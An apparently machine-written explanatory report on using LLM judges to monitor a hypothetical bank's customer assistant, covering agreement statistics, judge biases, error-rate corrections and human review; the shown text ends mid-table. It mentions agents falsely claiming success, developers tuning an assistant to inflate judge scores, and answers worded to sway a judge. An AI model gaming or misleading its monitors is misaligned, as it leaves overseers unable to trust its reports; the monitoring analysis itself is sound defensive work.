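Some judges can use tools. Suppose Northmere charged a customer $40 instead of $25 for each of three online transfers, and the agent refunded $30. A judge with tools can look up the transactions, calculate the correct refund as 3 × ($40 − $25) = $45, and mark the agent's refund as wrong. A judge without tools has to do the arithmetic as text and can use only the transactions included in its prompt.

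Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, reports that on 55 software-development tasks, a judge that could use tools and inspect the intermediate steps differed from the majority of human evaluators in 0.3% of decisions. A judge that saw only the final output differed in 31%. Part of the improvement must come from seeing more of the work, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of tools. Checking whether a program meets its requirements is also easier than checking whether an explanation of account terms is complete.

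A judge with tools is an agent and can make the same mistakes as other agents, so it should be able to read records but not change them. A bank doesn't need an LLM for a calculation that is always the same. Ahuja's working rule is "predict with the LLM, calculate with code, decide with the human", which seems right for refunds.

### Agreement with users' preferences

The case for LLM judges began with the 2023 study. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from six models to 80 open-ended questions. They then had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. These are the agreement rates for the first answer in each conversation:

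| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| With ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The well-known figure of 85% agreement between GPT-4 and people leaves out ties, which removed more than a third of the comparisons. The researchers also counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. Agreement was about 70% when the two models being compared were closely matched and nearly 100% when one was much better.

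People in this study chose the answer they preferred. That is a reasonable standard for a general chat assistant, but agreement with these preferences doesn't show that a judge can spot a misstated capital rule. Under the international Basel rules, a bank needs common equity of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets and total capital of at least 8%. Suppose a polished answer gives 8% as the minimum for common equity and a plain one correctly gives 4.5%. If 85 of 100 users prefer the polished answer and the judge picks it too, the judge agrees with 85% of users but has chosen the incorrect answer.

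*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also argues that agreement above 80% in chat doesn't establish reliability in every field or at every level of risk. A good judge can appear unreliable when compared with ordinary raters. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 online workers rated 900 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with the workers' average score was 0.58, while a typical worker's agreement with the other workers' average was 0.32. The researchers tended to side with the judge when they inspected its disagreements with workers.

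### Cohen's kappa

A judge's rate of agreement with experts can be misleading if most answers are good. Suppose experts label 1,000 of the assistant's answers and find 50 bad. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts on the other 950, or 95%, but misses all 50 bad ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own pass rate but assigned passes and fails at random. The experts pass 95% of answers and this judge passes 100%, so pₑ = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95. Since pₒ is also 0.95, kappa is zero.

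Suppose a second, better judge flags 60 answers, 40 of which are bad. It agrees with the experts on those 40 and on 930 sound answers, so pₒ is 0.97. Chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.05, or about 0.90, so kappa is 0.71. Raw agreement is only two points higher than the first judge's, but kappa reflects how much more useful the second judge is.

Kappa also depends on how common bad answers are. The better judge catches 80% of the bad answers and wrongly flags about 2% of the sound ones. At those rates, its kappa would be 0.78 if half the answers were bad but only about 0.4 if 1% were. A test set with many planted errors can therefore make a judge look better than it is. Northmere also needs separate rates for missed errors and false alarms, because kappa combines them and the bank will have to use both to correct its reported figures for the judge's mistakes.

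Verbal labels for kappa are not reliable either. *AppellateGen* (2026) calls a kappa of 0.452 between a language model judge and legal experts "substantial", but the customary scale labels that value "moderate" and starts "substantial" at 0.61.

A judge's scores can correlate perfectly with experts' scores without ever matching them, for example if the judge always scores exactly one point lower. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges with human raters on 1,994 items. Thirty-six of the judges reached a correlation of 0.80, but only 27 of those also agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.80).

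### Agreement with experts

The evidence from finance is recent and mostly comes from small samples. *ICBCBench* (2026) had finance experts and LLM judges assess research reports. *Fund2Persona* (2026) did the same for market commentary and personal investment advice, although only five of its 15 raters were finance professionals:

| Study | Judge's task | Human sample | Agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
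| *ICBCBench* | Choose the better report | 25 experts, 36 samples | 72.9% | About 50% |
| *Fund2Persona* | Choose the better advice | 15 raters, 10 cases each | 78.7% | 50% |
| *Fund2Persona* | Choose the best commentary | 15 raters, 10 cases each | 52.7% | 20% |

Correcting the last two rows for chance, as kappa does, gives 0.57 and 0.41. The judges of the research reports agreed with experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. But the researchers had kept only samples on which at least two experts strongly agreed, which probably made the judges' task easier.

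*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025), which introduces a Chinese financial benchmark, overstates the evidence that its judges can replicate expert audits. Three finance professionals reviewed a sample of the judges' work on 21 tasks, and the paper cites kappas of 0.64 to 0.84 as support. Those kappas measure how well the professionals agreed with one another, so they could be just as high if all three thought a judge was wrong.

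Studies in other fields have larger samples. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a judge based on Gemini 3 Pro matched human labels on 84% of 500 legal queries, with a kappa of 0.76. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which grades automatically written literature reviews, reports a kappa of 0.65 between judge and expert and 0.70 between two experts.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies, in which judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one of them, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases, but with the majority of experts in only 51%. A bank should therefore ask a vendor which expert opinion a judge was compared with, such as that of any one expert or that of the majority.

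Results for LLM judges are mixed. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), LLMs took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. An LLM judge's grades differed substantially from those of the examining committee, made up of experienced members of the chamber and judges.

Judges seem to do best on narrow questions. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), a GPT-4o judge answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 522 summaries of customer conversations, such as whether the summary was true to the conversation. It matched an expert auditor's labels better than human annotators did on almost every metric.

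A judge's performance can also vary widely between criteria in the same rubric. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), a study of chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis, kappa ranged from 0.97 for the criterion on missing referrals to 0.34 for the one on embellishment. Northmere should therefore measure agreement for each row of its rubric, because a judge that handles amounts well may still miss omitted conditions.

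A judge that agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other is a sensible goal for research reports, where two good analysts can differ. That standard is too low for questions about fees, which have one right answer. The finance results also concern overall quality, so a bank can learn little from them about how often a judge would catch a rare but serious mistake.

### Biases and their remedies

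The most systematic recent test of judges' biases comes from Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*. He gave five judges pairs of answers for which a fair verdict would be a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose, say, the longer answer, minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Zero means no bias, and 1 means that the judge always chose the longer answer:

| Judge | Preference for longer answers | Preference for formatted answers |
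|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Order bias, where a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers, was severe in 2023. When Zheng and colleagues swapped two similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. Soumik found a bias of 0.04 or less in all five of his judges and called it negligible, but he used two identical answers, a test the 2023 judges also passed. He cites another 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges tended to choose answer A whatever it contained. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) also finds order effects in judges that handle both images and text.

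The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdicts differ. In Soumik's tests, this raised agreement with people by 0.7 to 4.7 points on ordinary chat questions, but lowered accuracy for all five judges, by up to 11 points, on pairs designed to make a wrong answer look attractive. The second test counted every tie as a mistake because one answer in each pair was clearly better. A bank could send ties to a person instead. Grading answers one at a time avoids position bias altogether.

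Length bias varies by model. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. In Soumik's results, three judges still favour longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favours shorter ones. None of his remedies reduced the bias in every model. Even with a pass-or-fail rubric, Northmere should give its judge padded copies of failed answers to see whether any pass.

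A confident tone can also lead a judge to rate a wrong answer more highly, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes earlier research in which judges favoured answers with citations even when the citations were fabricated. This is a serious weakness in a bank, where a false claim with a link to the account terms looks more trustworthy than one without. Software can check whether a cited page exists, and the judge can then check whether that page supports the claim.

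Formatting had the largest effect that Soumik measured. Four of his five judges preferred answers with headings and lists to plain text with the same content, choosing the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time, so readability alone doesn't explain the judges' preference. Software can remove the formatting before the judge sees an answer, which costs almost nothing.

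The evidence that judges favour their own model family is less clear. In a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own answers a win rate 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself, and the researchers thought their data too limited for a conclusion.

Ahuja had four judges score the same 104 outputs from four models. GPT-5.5 ranked its own outputs first, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the related Haiku 4.5 both ranked Sonnet's first. The rankings by Sonnet and Haiku had a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.03 for those by GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ahuja takes the low figure as a strong sign of family bias. But both Claude judges also gave GPT-5.5's outputs high scores and only Gemini did not, so the low correlation may reflect how Gemini scores more than GPT-5.5's bias towards its own outputs. Choosing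 a judge from a different family is still prudent because it takes little effort.

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. When Soumik told Claude Sonnet 4 to reason step by step before its verdict, its agreement with people rose from 58% to 65%. The same change had almost no effect on GPT-4o. A typical prompt, reproduced in *TrustJudge* (2025), includes instructions to avoid position bias and ignore length, but the judge may not follow them. A bank should test several wordings on expert-labelled answers, then settle on one and treat any later edit as a change to the judge.

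A new version of the judge can also change the scores of an assistant that hasn't changed. Ahuja found that GPT-5.5 graded about 0.7 points lower than Sonnet on a five-point scale. If Northmere required an average of 4, an assistant that scored 4.3 with Sonnet could score 3.6 with GPT-5.5 and fail. Payzun and colleagues recommend keeping the judge on one version and calibrating its scores against answers that people have rated. Before switching judges, Northmere should run both on the same labelled answers.

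The text under review can also contain wording intended to influence the judge.

### Combining judges and remedies

Soumik's best remedy combines a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and both orders. It raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points and Gemini Flash's by 7.5. The paper is inconsistent about whether two or three of its improvements remain significant after correction for multiple tests, but both counts include these two. With the remedy, Gemini Flash reached 71% agreement, the highest in the main comparison, at about a fifteenth of Claude's cost.

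The same combination raised Llama's agreement on chat questions by 4.5 points but lowered its accuracy on the misleading pairs from 66.5% to 53.5%. Claude did best on those pairs with step-by-step reasoning alone, which raised its accuracy from 74% to 87%. Banks want to catch plausible wrong answers, so Northmere should choose its remedy by comparing results on misleading cases. Swapping the order barely changed the preference for formatting, so a bank can't rely on swapping to correct biases other than order.

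A panel takes a majority vote of several judges. If three judges each miss 20% of bad answers independently, the majority vote misses about 10%, but it still misses 20% if they all miss the same answers. Three judges that read the same outdated fee schedule will all pass the $20 overdraft fee, and their agreement may make the bank more confident in a wrong verdict.

In the psychosis study, a panel of three judges reached a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus. Its members scored 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 on their own. The panel did better than the average member but no better than the best one, and it needed three times as many calls as a single judge. It would be a reasonable choice for a bank that doesn't yet know which judge is best.

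Judges can also debate an answer before they vote. In one system that Yu describes, this raised the correlation with human ratings by roughly 10% to 16% over a single judge, provided the judges had different roles. But Soumik cites other work in which adding perspectives strengthened some biases.

The voting rule should depend on how much harm a missed error would do. If the panel flags an answer whenever any of its three independent judges does, it misses 0.8% of bad answers. But if each judge wrongly flags 2% of sound answers, the panel wrongly flags almost 6% of them. Payzun and colleagues recommend sending cases with high disagreement to an expert instead of averaging the scores. This works well for those cases, but it doesn't catch errors the judges share.

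### Affordable reading or unvalidated control

Supporters of LLM judges argue that only they can read everything at a reasonable cost. In *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), grading one investment report by hand took each expert tens of hours. If Northmere's assistant gave 10,000 answers a day and a person needed two minutes for each, reviewing them would take 333 hours a day. At Soumik's prices of $0.001 to $0.015 per evaluation, an LLM judge would cost $10 to $150 a day, although long documents and traces would cost more.

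Critics object that this arrangement uses one unvalidated model to check another. The judge may have learned the same mistakes as the assistant, and if developers tune the assistant to raise the judge's scores, those scores may rise without the assistant's answers becoming more accurate. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues against using an LLM's verdicts as ground truth, but its own code-quality benchmark relies on them. People scored 15 of the 54 code directories. The researchers then tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human scores on average, and used it to score the other 39. They explain that they would otherwise have had no benchmark.

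That admission supports the argument about cost, but it doesn't make the 39 labels reliable. The critics object mainly to a lack of validation, which a bank can remedy. Northmere's experts can label a sample of its own answers and compare their labels with the judge's. They should finish labelling before they see the judge's verdicts. When Zheng and colleagues showed people GPT-4 verdicts that differed from their own, people were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Some may have been correcting a mistake, but others may have just deferred to GPT-4.

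How much validation a judge needs depends on how the bank uses its verdicts. If the bank uses them only to choose which answers staff read, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of staff time. A missed error leaves the bank no worse off than if nobody had read the answer, as long as staff don't treat unflagged answers as correct. If the bank relies on the verdicts alone to decide whether a new version of the assistant goes live, a single type of error that the judge misses can affect every customer.

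For Northmere, an LLM judge is worth using as a screen even if imperfect, but it shouldn't make the final decision on a release. It should mainly look for missing conditions and wrongful refusals, since ordinary software can check the amounts.

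## From scores to alerts: sampling, error rates and human review

To monitor a system with an automated judge, a bank has to decide which conversations to score, what failure rate should trigger an alert and who responds. It also has to allow for the judge's mistakes, because even a fairly accurate judge raises many false alerts when it scores thousands of conversations a day.

### Which conversations to score

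Suppose Northmere's assistant now handles 50,000 conversations a day. At the prices Soumik reported, an LLM judge could score all of them for $50 to $750. Staff can read only a small sample, and the right sample depends on what the bank wants to learn.

A random sample of conversations shows how often the assistant fails. Sampling risky conversations more heavily finds more failures for the same effort, but the sample's plain average then overstates the overall failure rate. Suppose 48,000 conversations are routine and 2,000 concern fraud or disputed payments. Staff read 500 from each group and find 10 failures in the routine group (2%) and 50 in the risky group (10%). The plain average is 6%, but weighting each group by its share of all conversations gives 0.96 × 2% + 0.04 × 10%, or about 2.3%.

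Northmere could combine several kinds of check:

| What the bank checks | How much | Who or what checks it | What raises an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds and account lookups | All | Ordinary software | One breach, such as a refund to a stranger |
| Answers | All | LLM judge | A failure rate above the limit for that topic |
| Fraud and disputed payments | 100 a day | Specialist staff | One failure that could cost a customer money |
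| Random conversations | 1,000 a month | Staff who can't see the judge's verdict | A rise in failures that the judge missed |

If a bank runs a test every day with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will get about 18 false alarms a year even when nothing changes. Some methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, but they take longer to react. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests one such method on a small question-answering model. Harder questions began at step 200, and the error rate passed the allowed level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the comparison method did so at about step 530.

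### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Sensitivity is the share of real failures that a detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. A judge flags some real failures and also some sound conversations, so its flagged rate differs from the true failure rate. If the bank knows both figures, it can correct for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

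This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, a 1978 formula for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Suppose Northmere's judge flags 6% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The true rate is 0.03/0.77, or about 3.9%. For one day's 50,000 conversations, that gives:

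| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations | 1,558 | 390 | 1,948 |
| Sound conversations | 1,442 | 46,610 | 48,052 |
| Total | 3,000 | 47,000 | 50,000 |

Nearly half of the alerts are false. Reviewing all the alerts at two minutes each would take staff 100 hours a day. The correction gives a more accurate total, but it doesn't identify which alerts reviewers can skip.

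As the assistant improves, false alerts make up a larger share of all alerts. If only 0.1% of conversations were bad and the judge's specificity rose to 99%, Northmere would get about 40 true alerts a day and 500 false ones. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), an account of 21 LLM judges in use at the education company MagicSchool, describes false positives as the main way a mature set of judges fails.

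One of MagicSchool's remedies is to ask several judges in turn and stop as soon as one passes the output. This adds few judge calls, because most outputs pass the first judge. But if three judges each catch 80% of failures independently, the method catches only 51%, because all three must flag a failure. A bank that copies the method should also copy MagicSchool's pool of severe cases that must always fail.

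### Thresholds and what follows an alert

If the judge returns a score, the bank also chooses the score at which an alert goes off. These are hypothetical results for the same 1,948 bad conversations:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts a day | False alerts | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 90% | 6,656 | 4,805 | 97 |
| Middle | 80% | 97% | 3,000 | 1,442 | 390 |
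| High | 50% | 99.5% | 1,214 | 240 | 974 |

A low alert threshold makes sense for reports of stolen cards, where one missed failure can be very expensive, while a high one is enough for clumsy explanations. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares several statistical methods for raising alarms and finds that calibrating one fixed threshold is simple and effective. It also warns that such a monitor can't be more reliable than the signal it uses, including when someone tries to fool it.

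At Northmere, an alert could lead to these steps:

1. A reviewer compares the conversation with the current price list and the trace, and marks the alert as real or false.
2. She records the cause of a real failure and passes it to whoever can fix it, such as the team that maintains the fee schedule.
3. The bank searches for other customers who got the same wrong answer and corrects it.
4. Staff add the case to the reference set.

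The bank also needs a rule for switching the assistant off. In *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, Breeden (2025) recommends that banks set the triggers in advance and keep a workable fallback. Without a fallback, he expects managers to leave a faulty system running. Breeden is chief executive of Deep Future Analytics, which published the paper.

Staff would be a poor fallback for Northmere's assistant, because 50,000 conversations at five minutes each would take more than 500 people a full working day. The previous version of the assistant or a set of approved answers would be more realistic. Breeden suggests always sending a very small share of the work to the fallback, so the bank knows it still works.

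### How certain the corrected rate is

Northmere knows its judge's sensitivity and specificity only from conversations that people have labelled, so the 3.9% inherits the uncertainty in those labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for it, which in terms of failures is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √( f(1 − f)/n + (1 − r)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s + c − 1)

Here f is the flagged rate among n scored conversations, r is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. People have labelled m₁ bad conversations and m₀ sound ones. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% intervals for Northmere's 3.9% are:

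| Labelled conversations | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 bad, 200 sound | 0.0% to 6.5% |
| 100 bad, 1,000 sound | 2.4% to 5.3% |
| 500 bad, 1,000 sound | 2.4% to 5.2% |

Sound conversations matter so much because all the false alerts come from them. If the specificity were really 0.95, the true rate would be only 1.3%. Adding 400 bad conversations hardly narrows the interval, and scoring more conversations with the judge would help even less. Under the paper's rule for dividing up the labelling work, Northmere would label about six sound conversations for every bad one.

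At a 3.9% failure rate, staff would have to read about 2,600 randomly chosen conversations to find 100 failures. They could write artificial failures instead, but a judge may catch those more easily than real ones. If the judge's sensitivity to real failures were only 0.50, the same 6% flagged rate would mean a true failure rate of 6.4% rather than 3.9%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids estimating the two error rates separately. Experts label a random sample, the judge scores both that sample and all the other conversations, and the bank adjusts the experts' result:

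estimate = experts' rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

The number λ sets the judge's weight in the estimate. Plain PPI sets it to 1, and a refinement called PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that with large samples, plain PPI's estimates vary less than those from the Rogan-Gladen correction.

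Suppose experts find 41 failures in 1,000 random conversations. The judge flags 62 of the same conversations, including 33 of the 41 failures, and 6% of conversations overall. The methods give these results:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' labels alone | 4.1% | ±1.2 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 3.8% | ±1.5 points |
| PPI with λ = 1 | 3.9% | ±1.2 points |
| PPI with λ = 0.5 | 4.0% | ±1.0 points |

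In this example, the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise than using the expert labels alone. PPI with λ = 0.5 is more precise, and experts would need to label about 660 more conversations to match it without the judge. The correction can also fail to help with real judges. Lee and colleagues tested seven on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

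PPI can misestimate the failure rate when the labels are old. Suppose the assistant's failure rate doubles to 7.8% and the judge flags 9% of conversations. With last month's labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives about 7.8%, but PPI with λ = 0.5 gives only 5.5%. PPI assumes that the labelled sample represents current conversations, whereas the correction needs only the judge's error rates to stay the same. Northmere should therefore use PPI when it has a fresh random sample of labelled conversations, and the correction between samples.

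The judge can also become less reliable over time. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service whose staff label a new sample every week. An alert is triggered if the judge agrees with people less than they normally agree with each other, so a difficult sample alone doesn't trigger one. There were no alerts during the service's large live test, but staff reading the weekly samples still found kinds of failure that the agreement scores didn't show.

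Comparing two versions of an assistant needs the same care. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against ever running a significance test on raw judge scores. In one of his demonstrations, a judge in "substantial agreement" with people produced a difference that looked highly significant but wasn't real. For many numeric measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was almost perfect, probably because such a judge adds little random noise, so even a slight preference for one version's style looks like a clear result.

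Arawjo suggests using a judge this way only if the squared correlation between its scores and human scores is at least 0.4. In the example above it is 0.41, so Northmere's judge would barely qualify. His software requires at least 15 human labels to report results, which is far too few for Northmere because 15 random conversations would contain fewer than one failure on average.

### What a clean sample proves

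A sample with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean conversations, the failure rate could still be 1%. To claim fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, Northmere needs about 3,000 clean cases. If one failure turns up, it needs about 4,700 cases in total.

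The cases must be independent. Asking 100 questions 30 times each gives 3,000 answers but covers only 100 situations. The checker must also detect failures. If a judge catches 80% of them, the bank needs about 3,750 conversations without an alert to support the same claim.

A much weaker judge can make the calculation useless. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Its built-in judge flagged none of 100 rounds in one batch, which would put the upper limit at 3% if the judge were perfect. Human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same transcripts. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't help here, because a flagged rate of zero gives no information about failures the judge never catches.

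The rule also fails against an attacker. Suppose 1 message in 10,000 would make the refund agent pay the wrong person. A random sample of 3,000 messages has a 74% chance of containing none of these, and the bank could then correctly report a rate below 1 in 1,000. But an attacker doesn't pick messages at random and can keep trying until one works. A clean sample of ordinary traffic is evidence only about ordinary customers, so the bank also needs adversarial tests to cover attackers.

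### After a change of model, prompt or documents

A new model or prompt can introduce failures that earlier samples couldn't contain. Northmere could release one in stages:

1. It reruns the reference set several times, together with its known failures and its adversarial cases.
2. It runs the new version beside the old one on live questions. Customers see only the old version's answers, and the new version can't issue refunds.
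3. It gives the new version to 1% of customers and compares their conversations with everybody else's.
4. It extends the release, or goes back to the old version if failures exceed a limit that it set beforehand.

At 1% of traffic, the new version handles 500 conversations a day, so it takes six days to reach 3,000. A one-afternoon trial would reveal only common faults.

*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for LLMs that help investigate fraud and money laundering. Investigators first agree on the right results for sample cases. Software then checks the format and the policy rules, and a panel of LLM judges grades the output against a rubric that investigators wrote. Each stage logs the versions of the model, prompt, dataset, judge and policy. Northmere could use such a log to work out whether a sudden rise in alerts came from the assistant or from a new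 version of the judge.

When the document store changes, the bank should first correct the agreed answers in the reference set. It can then rerun the questions that depend on the changed page, along with recent customer questions for which the search returned that page. This takes much less work than testing everything, but a new page can displace an old one in searches on other subjects. Rerunning a smaller random set of questions would help catch this.

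The judge's error rates may differ for a new model. Suppose the new version still fails 3.9% of the time, but its mistakes are more convincing, so the judge's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.50. The judge now flags 4.8% of conversations. Using the old error rates, Northmere would calculate a true rate of 2.4% and conclude that the new version was much better.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge's accuracy can differ widely between the models it grades. He measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. Staff should therefore label a fresh sample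 of the new version's answers before the bank compares corrected rates.

Offline tests can also favour the worse version of an agent, as Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*. Their company, T-Tech, trained several versions of an agent that answers customers' questions about referral bonuses. One version, trained to follow human operators' style, won 74% of offline comparisons that didn't end in a tie. But in a nine-day randomised trial, it closed 78.6% of conversations without a human operator, compared with 84.4% for the competing version. Experts also found critical errors in 2.8% of its reviewed conversations, compared with 0.9% for the competing version.

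### People as the safeguard

Breeden argues that people are bad at watching for rare failures. He cites research on air traffic control, industrial inspection and military surveillance, in which people detected fewer problems the longer they watched. This may be because they become less alert or because sustained attention uses up mental resources.

Rarity makes this worse because people who expect to find nothing search less carefully. Researchers have observed this effect in airport screeners and inspectors of nuclear weapons parts. People also come to trust a system that is usually right. Breeden's examples include clinicians who accept a computer's wrong suggestion and drivers who stop watching the road.

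He writes that psychology has "proven" that people monitor such systems badly. That is too strong for this case, because none of the studies he cites examined bank staff reading an assistant's answers. A reviewer who compares one answer with a price list at her own pace has an easier task than someone watching a screen for hours. Still, with about 25 sound conversations for every bad one, Northmere's reviewers could easily start to skim.

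Breeden's remedy is to have an LLM select the conversations that people review. He would give this judge specific statements to check, because with a vague question, such as whether a message is ethical, the judge can repeat the assistant's bias. For Northmere, one statement could be "The answer gives the minimum balance for the 4% rate." This advice is sensible, but he reports no measurements of how well it works.

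Screening largely solves the problem of rarity among the alerts. In Northmere's example, 52% of flagged conversations are bad, compared with 3.9% of all conversations. But only 0.8% of the 47,000 conversations that the judge passes are bad, and reviewers who know the judge passed them may barely check them. The bank should mix some passed conversations into the review queue and hide the judge's verdicts from reviewers.

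*The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of how agents follow banking conduct rules, used such a design to check two LLM judges. Without seeing the judges' labels, the author coded 50 episodes that at least one judge had flagged and 50 that neither had. Even a careful reviewer can be wrong if part of the trace is missing, and the author later corrected nine of the codes because the coding sheet had left out an identity check that the bank's software had already run.

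Seeded test cases are another way to answer Breeden. The bank secretly adds conversations with known failures to the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, their estimated sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of 67% to 89%. Seeding also makes failures more common in the queue, which should help reviewers stay alert. The seeded cases must resemble real failures, and staff have to remove them before calculating the assistant's failure rate.

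A bank can also direct reviewers to the riskiest cases, but an LLM judge may be bad at identifying them. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents that claim success after failing a task. When reviewers could read 10% of the runs, selecting those runs with a small statistical classifier caught 72% of the false claims. Selecting them with the best LLM judge caught 13%, barely more than the 10% expected from random selection. Half of the classifier's alerts were false, so it was useful for choosing runs to review but not for blocking an agent automatically.

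Other methods look for signs of uncertainty. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses the model's internal activity to rank answers to financial questions for review. This was most useful when the model seemed sure of its answer. However, it works only if the bank runs the model itself, and the tests covered only small models and numerical answers. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) puts a range around each of the judge's scores, so staff can concentrate on answers with a wide range. Some bad answers would still get a narrow range if the judge were confident in the wrong score.

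Banks can limit human review of an agent's actions to those that matter most. If a manager has to approve only refunds above $100, she might see 40 requests a day instead of 2,000. Ryt Bank in Malaysia asks the customer to approve, decline or edit every transfer before it goes through. The customer can catch a wrong name or amount because she knows what she asked for. But she can't tell whether a fee the assistant quotes is correct, and after a hundred correct transfers she may approve the next one without reading it.

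Some evidence also favours human review. The developer of one LLM agent system ran 4,286 tests and 827 governance checks, and all of them passed during most of the system's silent failures. According to *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a person who used the product for 30 minutes a week found more of these failures than the automated checks did. This is one developer's account of one system. It doesn't contradict the psychological research, because the weekly session was short and the observer was looking for anything odd rather than waiting for one rare event.

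### What banks have published

Banks have published very little about how they monitor their assistants. The clearest figures come from Ryt Bank, which had more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month. Chua and colleagues report hallucinations in fewer than 1.5% of cases in the bank's production logs, mostly in answers to general questions. The bank tolerates up to 2% for such questions and 0.5% for transfers and bill payments.

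These limits are useful examples, but outsiders can't judge whether the bank meets them because the paper doesn't explain how staff chose the cases, how many they checked or who decided what counted as a hallucination. If staff found a rate of 1.5% in a random sample, they would need about 2,300 cases for the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be 2%. To support the 0.5% limit for payments, they would need about 600 cases with no failures. The assistant also discards a customer's messages and the model's decisions when a session ends, and the paper doesn't explain what is kept in the logs. Cho and colleagues' estimate of 21.9%, from a field test at another financial company, probably reflects a different way of counting as well as a different system.

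In *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026), Atreya, Wagner and colleagues at the British bank NatWest describe a customer-facing agent that sends reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments to the right team. They tested it on simulated customers based on historical data. Such tests are useful before a release, but they don't measure how often a live agent sends a real customer to the wrong team.

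T-Tech's account of its referral agent covers one narrow service, but it gives sample sizes and an error limit. It also shows how much a failure rate depends on what the company counts:

| What counted as a failure | Who judged it, and on what | Rate |
|---|---|---|
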